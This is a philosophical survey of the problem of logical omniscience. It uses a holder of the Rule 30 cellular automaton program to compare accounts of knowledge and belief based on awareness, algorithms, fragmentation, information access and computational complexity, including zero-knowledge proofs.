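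The verdict on the trillionth row depends on what awareness means. Schipper's *Awareness* (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In this sense the holder is aware of the sentence "the centre cell of row 10¹² is black", because it understands the sentence. If the cell is black, the holder also knows the sentence implicitly, and so by the definition knows it explicitly. One could instead put on the list only those sentences whose truth the agent can work out within a given time. This gives the intuitive verdict, but only because someone has already decided which sentences the agent can work out in that time.

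Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, find a different fault in Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge. Two students have to say whether a certain angle measures 30 degrees. Both implicitly know all the geometry they need, but one is unaware of a theorem about exterior angles on which the proof depends. Fagin and Halpern's definition still credits her with explicit knowledge of the answer, because she implicitly knows it and is aware of the question. Kubono and Tojo therefore treat two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if the worlds differ only in matters the agent is unaware of. An agent explicitly knows only what is true in all the worlds it cannot distinguish, whether because of this unawareness or because it lacks the information to tell them apart. Under this definition, the student who is unaware of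 the theorem does not explicitly know the answer.

The repair would also deny knowledge of row 10¹² to a holder who could not conceive of the rows in between, but the holder here can conceive of any of them, since it can pick out any cell by row and position. The holder is in much the same position as a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many lines of play to search, a case that Kubono and Tojo say their logic does not cover.

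In *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2020), Peter Hawke, Aybüke Özgün and Francesco Berto look for principles that apply to knowledge, whoever has it. They give each sentence a topic as well as truth conditions. They explain failures of closure by three factors: a conclusion can introduce a new topic, an agent can keep its knowledge in fragments it has not combined, and new information can undermine what it knew before. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026), Kubyshkina and Petrolo use topics to define ignorance. An agent is ignorant whether p if it does not grasp the topic of p, or if p is true in some worlds compatible with its information and false in others. They adapt Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could consider whether England would avoid a war with France but had no conception of nuclear war.

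By this definition, the holder is not ignorant of the cell's colour, because it grasps the topic and only one world is compatible with its information. The other two factors don't seem to help either, because the holder can keep the whole program in one place and expects no evidence against it.

### Knowing what one's own procedure returns

Halpern and colleagues model an agent's state as its data and an algorithm. Given a sentence and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of the sentence if and only if the answer is "Yes". "No" means that the agent does not know the sentence to be true, and "?" means that the agent can't compute whether it knows this.

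The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because otherwise an agent would too easily count as having one. For any given sentence, either an algorithm that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" gives the right answer. An agent could run both, but it would learn nothing unless it knew which to trust. Halpern and colleagues conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it.

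Suppose the holder's algorithm applies Rule 30 directly and gives up after a billion updates. It returns "Yes" when asked whether the centre cell of row 3 is black, and "?" when asked the same about row 10¹². The holder therefore knows the first cell's colour but not the second's, as most people would say. A second holder might have the same program text but a better algorithm, one that uses the alternation near the right-hand edge. Unlike the first holder, it would know that the second cell from the right in row 10¹² is white. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar case in cryptography. An encrypted message contains all the information about the original text, so anyone who intercepts it implicitly knows the text, but only someone with the secret key can work it out in practice.

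An algorithm is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only for sentences the agent implicitly knows and "No" only for sentences the agent does not implicitly know. If the algorithm is sound, and the agent counts as aware of exactly the sentences for which the algorithm returns "Yes" or "No", then algorithmic knowledge is the same as Fagin and Halpern's explicit knowledge. The model can also reproduce Levesque's logic, and it can reproduce Konolige's if the agent's rules allow a procedure that always finishes.

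Algorithmic knowledge is defined so generally that even an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the concept has no interesting properties of its own unless one restricts the algorithms. The algorithm must finish within one *round*, the model's basic unit of activity, but the modeller chooses the length of a round for convenience. If a round lasted 32 million years, the holder could know the trillionth centre cell. Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets later proposed a test based on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem.

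An answer of "?" also gives the holder no basis for betting. Halpern and Pucella's *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005) allows randomized algorithms that are sometimes wrong, and treats their answers as evidence of a certain strength. This helps only if the holder has an algorithm whose answers about the cell are right more often than chance.

### How small steps add up

A theory that allows agents to miss consequences should still specify which ones a competent agent won't miss. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019), offer a test. Suppose you believe that it is raining, and that the streets are wet if it is. When someone asks whether the streets are wet, you should be able to say yes immediately. They argue that existing theories of impossible worlds cannot describe agents who pass this test but are not logically omniscient.

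Some of these theories admit a world for any set of sentences, however contradictory. An agent can then believe any sentence without believing any other, so nothing in the theory requires it to draw even the easiest conclusion. The holder might know the rule and row 0 but never work out row 1. Other theories require impossible worlds to obey a logic weaker than the classical one, much as Levesque's situations do. An agent then believes everything that follows from its beliefs in that weaker logic. Bjerring and Skipper point out that this misdescribes, for example, a theorem-proving program that uses classical logic but runs out of time.

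The obvious compromise is to require agents to believe only the *trivial* consequences of their beliefs, those they can derive in a few steps, but this still commits them to believing everything they could ever derive. Any proof is a series of small steps, and the requirement applies to each one. For Rule 30, suppose that a holder who believes the colours of three neighbouring cells also believes the colour of the cell beneath them. If it believes the colours in row 0, it must also believe those in row 1, row 2, and so on down to row 10¹². The requirement doesn't involve time, so the holder has all these beliefs at once.

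Bjerring had proved a related result about the worlds themselves in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013). He quotes a letter from David Lewis to Graham Priest. Lewis wrote that any use of impossible worlds seems to require distinguishing subtle from blatant impossibilities, and that he did not understand this distinction. Bjerring makes it precise by calling a world blatantly impossible if one step of reasoning exposes a contradiction in it. He then proves that if every world settles the truth of every sentence, a theory that admits any impossible worlds must admit some blatantly impossible ones.

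Rule 30 helps show why. In one impossible world, the rule and row 0 are correct but the centre cell of row 10¹² has the wrong colour. Every cell in this world has some colour, so some row must be the first to differ from the true pattern. In that row, some cell is wrong although the three cells above it are right. Anyone who looks at those four cells can see that they break the rule, so the world is blatantly impossible. But the holder would have to find them, and they could be anywhere among some 10²⁴ cells. Bjerring's definition depends only on how easy the contradiction is to recognise, not on how hard it may be to find.

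Jago offered another solution in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge* (2014). He accepts that agents sometimes fail to know trivial consequences of what they know, but argues that it is never determinate that they have missed any particular one. The holder's knowledge would then end somewhere between row 1 and row 10¹², but one could never correctly say of any particular row that the holder knows it and not the next. This treats the limit of knowledge as vague, like the limit of baldness or tallness. It explains why nobody can find an exact limit, but it gives no rough location for the limit.

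### Counting steps

Rasmussen (2015), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic and Logical Omniscience*, argues that many earlier repairs failed because they did not properly separate knowledge from reasoning. His logic tracks how an agent's knowledge changes as it reasons. Bjerring and Skipper develop the same idea for belief. In their account, a competent agent need not already believe the trivial consequences of its beliefs, but it must be able to infer them. Someone asked about the wet streets may have had no belief about them until then. The question prompts the inference, and the answer comes from the resulting belief state.

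This blocks the argument that led from row 0 to row 10¹². A holder that believes the colours in row 0 can move to a state in which it also believes those in row 1, but it does not believe them until it makes that move, and it has to move again to reach row 2. The holder is competent throughout, because it can always work out the next cell, but it is never omniscient.

The theory also gives the number of steps to a conclusion. If one application of Rule 30 to three cells counts as one step, the centre cell of row 1 is one step away. By a direct run, the centre cell of row 1,000 is about a million steps away, and that of row 10¹² about 10²⁴. These numbers depend on which inferences count as a single step. A holder that has proved that the second cell from the right alternates could use this as a rule to infer that cell's colour in any row in one step. Bjerring and Skipper leave open both the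 rules and the number of steps an agent can easily take, because what is trivial for a logician may be difficult for a first-year student.

The logic in *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) assigns costs to evidence but not to inference. In one example, an observer watches a device output binary digits and needs n units of time to see n digits. This would suit someone watching Rule 30's centre column appear. But under one of the logic's rules, if one sentence provably implies another, any budget that covers evidence for the first also covers evidence for the second. The holder already has evidence for the program, so evidence for the value of the trillionth centre cell requires no additional budget. By the same rule, a budget that covers evidence for anything also covers evidence for every logical truth. Majer and colleagues mention hard mathematical proofs as a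 reason why evidence for a logical truth might be expensive, but in their logic, evidence for a theorem with a very hard proof costs no more than evidence for "it is raining or it is not".

Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, treats the inferences themselves as requiring effort. The framework models the effort an agent uses to carry out a task with its chosen strategy, and it allows the agent to create new rules along the way. Two agents that start from the same beliefs can therefore need very different amounts of effort to reach the same conclusion. An agent that has the program for Rule 30 can count the steps its own method needs to compute the trillionth row, but it does not know the minimum number of steps required.

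## 1978 to 2022: whether stored information counts as belief

Counting steps shows how much work a holder must do to reach a conclusion, but it doesn't show how many steps away a conclusion can be and still count as something the holder believes. From the late 1970s, philosophers of mind approached this problem by asking what makes a piece of information a belief. They asked this because people believe many things they have never put into words, and also have information that they can't use when they need it.

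### The chess program's queen

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Daniel Dennett recalls hearing the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no line to that effect, and the habit came from other instructions working together.

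*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes two ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out early. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, which suits the middle of a game, few opening moves will score well and the program will turn to the queen too soon. Alternatively, the program might be weak at controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might exploit this to draw the queen out. Cummins remarks that in this second case, bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

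Cummins would deny that the program believes "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", even if that rule were one of its lines. A rubber band stretches when pulled without believing anything about stretching. To believe a rule, a system must be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. By this test, a chip wired to update cells according to Rule 30 believes nothing about Rule 30, but the holder believes the rule because it has the text and can reason from it.

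Cummins describes directions to his house that consist only of left and right turns and numbers of houses to pass. Someone who had these directions and similar ones to Paul's house couldn't tell whether the two men live in the same place without following both sets, on the ground or on a map. The holder also has to follow its rule to find out the output. But the rule and row 0 entail every cell, while the directions don't entail an address because they leave out the streets.

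### Beliefs that no one has formed

Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, but few have ever thought about it. In *Is There Mental Representation?*, Harman says that they believe it implicitly, because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it and they can infer it with no real thought. This is much narrower than implicit belief in Levesque's logic, which includes every consequence of a person's explicit beliefs, so "easily inferred belief" is a better name for Harman's notion here.

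Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, adds a reason not to form such beliefs in advance. A mind is finite, and filling it with the consequences of existing beliefs would waste time and leave no room for anything else. A person can believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003 and so on indefinitely, as long as these beliefs take up no memory.

By Harman's rule, the holder believes that the centre cell of row 1 is black before thinking about it, but has no belief about the centre cell of row 10¹². The argument that small steps add up does not defeat the rule, because the rule measures how easily a claim can be inferred from the beliefs the agent has actually formed. Row 2 follows easily from row 1, but a holder that has formed beliefs only about row 0 must work out row 1 first, and to reach row 20 it will need to write down its work.

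Plato's *Meno* offers a far more generous standard. In it, Socrates leads a slave boy through a piece of geometry by asking questions. As Parikh reads the passage, Socrates seems to argue that the boy already believed whatever he could come to believe through such a discussion. Parikh points out that deduction would then be unnecessary, yet Socrates had to lead the boy through one. A patient enough questioner could lead the holder to row 10¹² in the same way, so by Socrates' standard the holder already believes the colour.

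Harman also worried that all beliefs might be like the one about 107. Believing something might only be an ability to respond suitably when the occasion arises, with no corresponding sentence or picture in the mind. He thought this was probably wrong, because the best available account of implicit belief assumes that people have some explicit beliefs, but he called the evidence weak.

### Stored or available

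Robert Stalnaker's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991) begins with the usual defence of theories that assume logical omniscience, which is that they idealise, leaving out limits on memory and computing to study knowledge by itself. Stalnaker replies that deduction exists only because of those limits. An agent that already had every consequence of its beliefs would have nothing to deduce and no need to deliberate about what to do. The idealisation therefore distorts any account of an agent working something out, as the holder does whenever it runs the program.

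A natural alternative is to count only the sentences stored in an agent's memory as its beliefs. This seems to remove the problem of logical omniscience, because storing a sentence doesn't store what follows from it. But it excludes 104 + 3 = 107, which people can use as readily as anything they have memorised, and it includes stored sentences that the agent can't find. Searching a large memory takes computation, so the limits that the idealisation left out still matter even when the agent has stored the exact sentence it needs.

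Stalnaker concludes that what matters is whether the information is available to guide what the agent says and does. But availability depends on the question. Most people need some time to find the prime factors of 1591 but can check fairly quickly that they are 37 and 43, even though the information is the same in both cases. Suppose we count information as available if a person can produce it within a fixed time that is long enough for the check but too short for the search. It is then unclear whether the person knows the prime factors of 1591.

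### Compartments

Stalnaker had already proposed part of an answer in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, in the chapter later reprinted as *The Problem of Deduction*. He suggested that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each guiding behaviour in different situations. David Lewis had made a similar proposal in 1982. In one example, Andy treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west when he walks to Leicester Square, and north to south when he goes by train. Each of his two mental maps is consistent, but they contradict each other.

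Closure then holds inside each compartment but not across them. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) gives the example of someone who knows in one compartment that it is raining, and in another that if it rains, AC Milan's game will be cancelled. This person doesn't know that the game is off until they put the two together.

Dividing beliefs into compartments works less well for someone who holds the Rule 30 program. Bjerring and Tang show that if a single compartment contains a proof's premises and all the rules of inference it needs, the agent knows the conclusion in that compartment, however long the proof. Rule 30 and its starting row fit on one line, and there is no reason to think the holder keeps them in separate compartments. A holder who did couldn't work out even row 1.

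### Information for a task

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which contain the same entries as an ordinary phone book but sort them by number. A hacker could use one to find out immediately who had a given number, which might take hundreds of pages of reading in an ordinary book. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this example to argue that a description of an agent's information is incomplete unless it includes the tasks for which that information is immediately available.

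Elga and Rayo discuss a word puzzle about whether any English word ends in the letters MT. Many people get stuck, though they can spell "dreamt" and would agree at once that it fits if someone mentioned it. In Elga and Rayo's view, people who solve the puzzle gain no new information, but information they already had becomes accessible for a new task.

An *access table* lists the situations in which an agent has to answer or act, with the information accessible in each. The table for someone stuck on the puzzle has one row for questions that mention "dreamt", where the spelling is accessible, and another for filling in the blanks before MT, where it is not. Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief when the table as a whole, rather than any single row, predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily expect of someone with that belief.

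*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) turns this into a theory of decision by giving each row its own coherent credences. These credences are about possible worlds, including worlds where words such as "and" work differently, so an agent can doubt whether a complicated logical sentence is true. But when the agent attends to certain sentences, its credences must respect the obvious logical links between those sentences. For example, Gottlob Frege understood the axioms of his system, but the contradiction in them became accessible to him only when a letter from Bertrand Russell drew his attention to a particular instance of one axiom.

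In this theory, thinking means attending to new sentences and updating every row on what they make obvious. In one example, John Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a long formula about sun and wind is true. He doesn't see that the formula is a contradiction, so the bet looks attractive. He attends to its parts one at a time, finds that the first amounts to "it is sunny", and continues until his credence in the whole formula is 0, so he declines the bet. He could stop at any stage, and he continues only if he expects more thinking to be worthwhile.

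The theory can therefore describe Savage's bettor, who has to decide whether a digit is worth computing. It is less useful for setting the bettor's starting credence because, as with Garber's condition, a credence of 0.97 that the trillionth centre cell is black would be as acceptable as 0.5.

Compartments also cause trouble within a single situation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes an agent who, in some situation, finds it obvious that A entails B and that B entails C. Coherent credences for that situation must then respect the entailment from A to C, even if the agent would fail to spot it. A holder thinking about the general rule and row 0 together seems to be in this position for every cell. Elga and Rayo could answer, as they do for Frege, that the rule's application to a particular cell becomes accessible only when the holder attends to that cell. But reaching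 row 10¹² would then take about 10²⁴ shifts of attention, and the number of updates would explain the holder's ignorance without divisions in its mind. Schwarz makes a similar complaint in *Logical omniscience*, that existing models of compartments don't account for how a chess player who overlooks a checkmate can usually combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* favors explaining such limits by how a system handles its representations. Its example is a machine that Stalnaker invented for another purpose. The machine receives two whole numbers, and a separate component detects whether each one is odd. Together the two outputs determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on this until someone connects them to an XOR gate. The missing gate explains the limit, so there is no need to suppose that the machine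 has two belief states.

### An access table for Rule 30

Suppose the holder is a person who has memorised the rule and owns a computer that performs a billion updates a second. The delay in getting an answer matters most for this holder, but Elga and Rayo's tables don't record it because they include only what is available immediately.

| Question | How the holder answers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
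| What colour is the centre cell of row 0? | From memory | None |
| What colour is the centre cell of row 1? | By applying the rule once | About a second |
| What colour is the centre cell of row 1,000,000? | By running the program | About 17 minutes |
| What colour is the second cell from the right in row 10¹²? | By running the program, if no shortcut comes to mind | About 32 million years |
| Does the second cell from the right change colour at every step? | By checking the rule at the edge | About half a minute |
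| What colour is the centre cell of row 10¹²? | By running the program | About 32 million years |
| Does the centre column ever start repeating for good? | By no known method | Unknown |

The two questions about the second cell from the right resemble the word puzzle. A holder who has never looked at the edge of the pattern may see no way to answer the question about row 10¹². Asking whether the cell alternates suggests what to check, much as mentioning "dreamt" does, and the holder can then answer both questions within half a minute. No one knows of a similar hint for the centre cell.

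### A rule, a printed table and an encrypted one

Ruth has the rule and the computer. Tom doesn't know the rule, but he has a printed table of the centre column down to row 10¹², which he rightly trusts. At 10,000 cells to a page, it fills 200,000 volumes of 500 pages each. Esme has the same volumes, encrypted with a 128-bit key. She knows the encryption method but not the key. She also knows the column's first thousand colours, so she could recognise the right key if she tried it. Without them she couldn't, because the column looks random and so would the output of a wrong key.

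Each of the three has information that settles the colour of the trillionth centre cell. The accounts differ on who believes it:

| What belief requires | Ruth (rule) | Tom (printed table) | Esme (encrypted table) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the agent's beliefs entail it | Believes it | Believes it | Believes it |
| A stored sentence | Does not believe it | Believes it, if print counts as memory | Does not believe it |
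| An easy inference (Harman) | Does not believe it | Does not believe it until he looks it up | Does not believe it |
| Access for a task (Elga and Rayo) | No access | Access within minutes, when asked by row number | No access |

Tom's advantage depends on the question. If someone asks him where the column first has thirty black cells in a row, he should expect to read about two billion cells to find out, assuming the column behaves like a series of coin tosses. At ten cells a second, that would take nearly seven years. His volumes are like a phone book for someone who has a number and wants the name. They also contain nothing about row 10¹² + 1, which Ruth's rule covers as fully as any other row.

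Testing a billion keys a second, Esme would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the right one. If she learned Ruth's rule, she would do better to leave the books closed and run the program. She could memorise every encrypted page and still have only beliefs about meaningless symbols. Stich's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* distinguishes beliefs from other states that help to produce them. People have conscious access to their beliefs and can combine them with others in inference. Until Esme finds the key, she has no such access to the colours encrypted in her pages and can't use them in inference.

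In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers raise the question of whether Tom's books could count as part of his memory. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was there before he opened the notebook, just as other people believe what they can remember. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also endorsed the entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires this.

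Tom can't carry 200,000 volumes, but the column down to row 10¹² needs only 125 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. If he always had the phone with him and trusted it, he would meet all of Clark and Chalmers's conditions except past endorsement, since he has never seen most of the entries. Esme's phone would fail the easy-access condition. The case doesn't support saying that Ruth has a belief about the colour, because Clark and Chalmers argue about where information can be stored, and she hasn't stored the colour anywhere.

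In the earlier rows, it is harder to justify saying that Tom believes what his phone will show but Ruth doesn't believe what hers will. If Ruth's phone were as fast as her computer, it could compute any centre cell down to about row 30,000 within a second. Over that range, neither would notice if someone swapped their phones. Elga and Rayo borrow Parikh's analogy of a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand.

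### Quick and slow

But if Ruth believes the colour for row 30,000, it is hard to see why she doesn't believe it for row 31,000, which takes only slightly longer. Row 1,000,000 takes 17 minutes, and no row in between marks an obvious change. Critics can therefore object that any line between quick and slow access is arbitrary, and that what someone believes shouldn't depend on such a line.

One reply is that there is no exact line. In *Change in View* (1986), Harman treats implicit belief as a matter of degree that depends on how easily and automatically the agent can make the inference. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel argues that when people sincerely profess one thing and habitually act on another, it is not quite right either to say that they believe what they profess or to deny it. His cases involve conflict rather than delay, but the same description seems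 to suit Ruth and row 1,000,000. If so, the lack of an exact line is no objection, as with Jago's vague limit to knowledge, and row 1 and row 10¹² still fall clearly on opposite sides.

Elga and Rayo can also let the task set the time limit. In another of their examples, Watson has only seconds left before noon to solve a logic problem and prevent an explosion. Whether he could have solved it by evening makes no difference to what he should do. Similarly, Ruth can use the colour for row 1,000,000 in a bet that closes tomorrow but not in one that closes in ten minutes. This also makes it less odd that someone could gain beliefs by buying a faster machine, because the machine gives access to information the buyer already had. However, when Ruth has no particular task, there may be no answer to whether she has a belief about the colour.

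Critics have also worried that an access table could become a mere list of everything an agent would do, which would explain nothing. Elga and Rayo answer that its rows should be specific enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to keep the description systematic. For Ruth, a separate table row for each cell would be too specific. It would be more useful to group the cells by method and give each group's delay. The centre cell of row n takes about n² updates, while the second cell from the right takes almost none once she has noticed that it alternates. Her computer's speed then matters less than it might seem, because a machine a thousand times faster would move her one-second limit only from about row 30,000 to row 1,000,000. A more principled limit might depend on how fast the work grows as n increases.

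## 1985 to 2013: knowing as being able to compute in time

Computer scientists usually measure computing time by how fast the number of steps grows as questions get longer, because the time in seconds depends on the machine. From 1985, some of them used this measure to define knowledge, proposing that an agent knows what it can compute in a feasible number of steps.

### Polynomial and exponential time

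Let n be the length of a question, counted in digits or other symbols. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, times a constant. It takes *exponential time* if the number grows like 2ⁿ. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while trying every string of n binary digits takes 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, the times are:

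| n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1 millisecond | About 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

A machine a thousand times faster could multiply numbers about 32 times as long in the same time, but could exhaustively search strings only ten binary digits longer. Computer scientists therefore usually treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time as infeasible. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, adds that the distinction hardly depends on the type of computer or how the question is written down.

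For Rule 30, the length of the question is the number of digits in the row number, which is 13 for row 10¹². Each extra digit makes the row number ten times larger and a direct run a hundred times longer, so finding the centre cell by running the program takes exponential time. The second cell from the right alternates from row to row, so the last digit of the row number is enough to determine it. The distinction therefore separates the two cells without setting a time limit in seconds, at least until someone finds a fast method for the centre column.

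### Knowledge in a message

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of the theorem. Existing theories of knowledge were unsuitable because they treated every participant as having unlimited computing power. In those theories, people learn only about events they missed but others witnessed. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a theory of how agents with limited resources learn about things they can already observe, as scientists do when they study nature.

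In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed that a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation that the receiver could not feasibly carry out. A hundred random bits contain a hundred bits of information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have tossed a coin a hundred times. Their other example is a reporter who considers phoning a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could make up the same conversation at home, there is no point in calling. If the invented conversation would match a real one with probability 1/4, the call conveys at most two bits of knowledge.

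By this measure, a holder that cannot feasibly compute the colour of a centre cell gains at most one bit from being told it, since it could guess correctly half the time. It gains nothing from being told the colour of the second cell from the right.

Their main example comes from number theory. A number x is a *quadratic residue* modulo m if some square leaves remainder x when divided by m. For example, 4 is a quadratic residue modulo 15 and 7 is not. This is easy to check for anyone who has the prime factors of m, but no one knows a fast general method without them. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that x is not a residue, without revealing the factors:

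1. The verifier picks a random number r and secretly tosses a coin. It sends the remainder of r² for heads, or of x times r² for tails.
2. The prover replies with the result of the coin toss.
3. They repeat this many times, and the verifier accepts if every reply is right.

If x is not a residue, the verifier sends a residue for heads and a non-residue for tails, so the prover can always tell how the coin landed. If x is a residue, heads and tails look identical to the prover, which has about one chance in a million of guessing 20 tosses correctly. A verifier that follows the rules receives only the results of its own coin tosses, which it already knew.

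Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, point out that a dishonest verifier could send 42 instead and learn whether 42 is a residue. They give a more elaborate protocol that prevents this. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier, even when it cheats, sees only what it could have generated in polynomial time from the fact that the theorem is true. This definition would be pointless if the verifier were logically omniscient, because it would already know the factors of m and no proof could tell it anything.

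### Extracting a secret

Defining what it takes to have knowledge is harder. The definition has to connect a program to the agent because, as with algorithmic knowledge, it is not enough that some program outputs the right answer. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, develop a suggestion by Goldwasser and colleagues. A party knows a secret if a fast program, the *knowledge extractor*, can output the secret by interacting with that party.

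Suppose a prover claims to know a number s whose square leaves remainder x when divided by m. In a standard protocol, the prover picks a random r and sends the remainder of r². The verifier then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for r or for r times s, and checks the reply by squaring it. A prover that does not know s can prepare for either question but not both, so it passes half the time. An extractor, unlike the verifier, can restart the prover from the moment after it sent r² and ask the other question. It then has both r and r times s, and can divide to get s.

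Earlier definitions required nothing of the extractor unless the prover convinced the verifier often enough. Bellare and Goldreich show that this left out some provers that succeeded rarely, but too often to ignore. In their definition the extractor must always succeed, but it may take longer when the prover convinces the verifier less often.

They also let the prover have any amount of computing power, and count each exchange with it as a single step for the extractor. Oddly, this means that a holder of the Rule 30 program that would run it for 32 million years and then answer correctly already counts as knowing the trillionth centre cell, because the extractor only has to ask. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) requires the prover to take about as long on the extraction as on the proof. The proof itself can still take any amount of time, so excluding the holder would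 also require limiting its running time.

### Two descriptions of a prime

Aaronson asks what people mean when they call a prime number "known". The volunteer project GIMPS (2024) discovered the largest prime currently known, p = 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Let p′ be the first prime larger than p. Nobody would accept p′ as a new record, even though its description, like the formula for p, picks out exactly one number, and that number is certainly prime. A program could find p′ by testing p + 1, p + 2 and so on, and would have to succeed before reaching 2p, because there is always a prime between a number and its double.

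Aaronson's explanation is that a fast algorithm can write out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 for any k, in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. Nobody has a comparably fast algorithm that provably finds the next prime after 2ᵏ − 1. For example, it is easy to work out that p ends in 1, because the last digits of powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, but nobody knows the last digit of p′.

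The difficulty is that the next prime, p′, might be very far away. Primes of this size are about 94 million apart on average, but some gaps are longer. The Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Aaronson wrote, would limit the gap after a prime with n binary digits only to about n times the square root of 2ⁿ, which is exponential in n. Cramér's conjecture would reduce the limit to about n². If someone proved it, p′ would count as known by Aaronson's criterion. But there could still be almost 2 × 10¹⁶ candidates to test, each with 41 million digits, so even the last digit of p′ might remain unknown.

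### Knowing how

Aaronson applies the same idea to Stalnaker's example of 1591, whose prime factors most people can check more easily than they can find. In his view, to ask whether someone knows an answer is to ask whether they have a fast method for answering a family of similar questions. Most people have one for multiplying numbers but not for factoring them.

If agents can combine any methods they know, they might end up able to compute everything, and the problem of omniscience would return. In 1965 Alan Cobham proposed axioms for feasible computation that avoid this. They start with simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and let any feasible function be applied to the output of another. The functions built this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time. An agent could therefore know how to compute everything that follows from the axioms and still be far from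 omniscient.

The axioms also limit the argument that small steps add up. They let an agent repeat a feasible step only about as many times as there are binary digits in some number it has already computed. A holder that can work out each row from the one before can therefore repeat this a number of times polynomial in the length of the row number, but not, in general, as many times as the row number itself, which a direct run requires.

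### A test for logics of knowledge

In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) apply a similar limit to logics instead of agents. They object that earlier repairs cannot explain why many adults have mastered a strategy that never loses at tic-tac-toe, while nobody has one for chess. Under their test, a logic avoids omniscience if its valid knowledge claims always have reasonably short justifications. Whenever "the agent knows F" is valid in the logic, F must have a proof whose length is bounded by one fixed polynomial in the length of that claim. A stronger version requires a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs the proof from the claim.

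They compare the proof with the whole knowledge claim rather than with F alone, because the claim can include information about how the agent knows F. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem does not by itself help anyone prove it, but a computer can check the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map) if given its machine-readable proof.

In Hintikka's logic, the claim "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. To pass the test, the logic would need a proof of polynomial length for every tautology. Most complexity theorists think this is impossible, but no one has proved it. Replacing the rule that agents know every theorem with a rule that they know only the axioms doesn't help, because the agents can still derive the same theorems, and the proofs get longer.

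A logic can pass the weaker test by counting the steps an agent needs to learn something, provided that the length of a proof is its number of lines. If an agent needs m steps to learn "if A then B" and n steps to learn A, it needs m + n + 1 to learn B. The claim "the agent knows F in n steps" counts as longer when n is larger, so a long proof goes with a long claim. To pass the stronger test, a logic must also record in the claim how the steps fit together and which axioms they use.

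For Rule 30, the logic could include a claim that the holder knows the trillionth colour in about 10²⁴ steps. Artemov and Kuznets would count this claim as about 10²⁴ symbols long, as if someone had written the number in tally marks. In ordinary notation the number takes only 25 digits, and the proof would again be far too long for the claim. Their test is a reasonable check on whether a logic tracks how much work reasoning takes, but it doesn't determine how many steps are too many for the holder to count as knowing the colour now.

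### Programs with no shortcut

Some programs provably have no fast shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem*, which implies that machines can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. The proof resembles the argument about the halting problem, but it limits how long the machines can run.

Suppose that a predictor K can read any program's text and report whether the program, given its own text as input, answers "yes" within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the number of symbols in the text. Suppose also that K needs far fewer than 2ⁿ steps. We could then write a program N that runs K on whatever text it receives and gives the opposite answer. Since K is fast, N finishes within the limit. When N is given its own text, K's prediction is therefore wrong, whichever answer K gives, so no such predictor exists.

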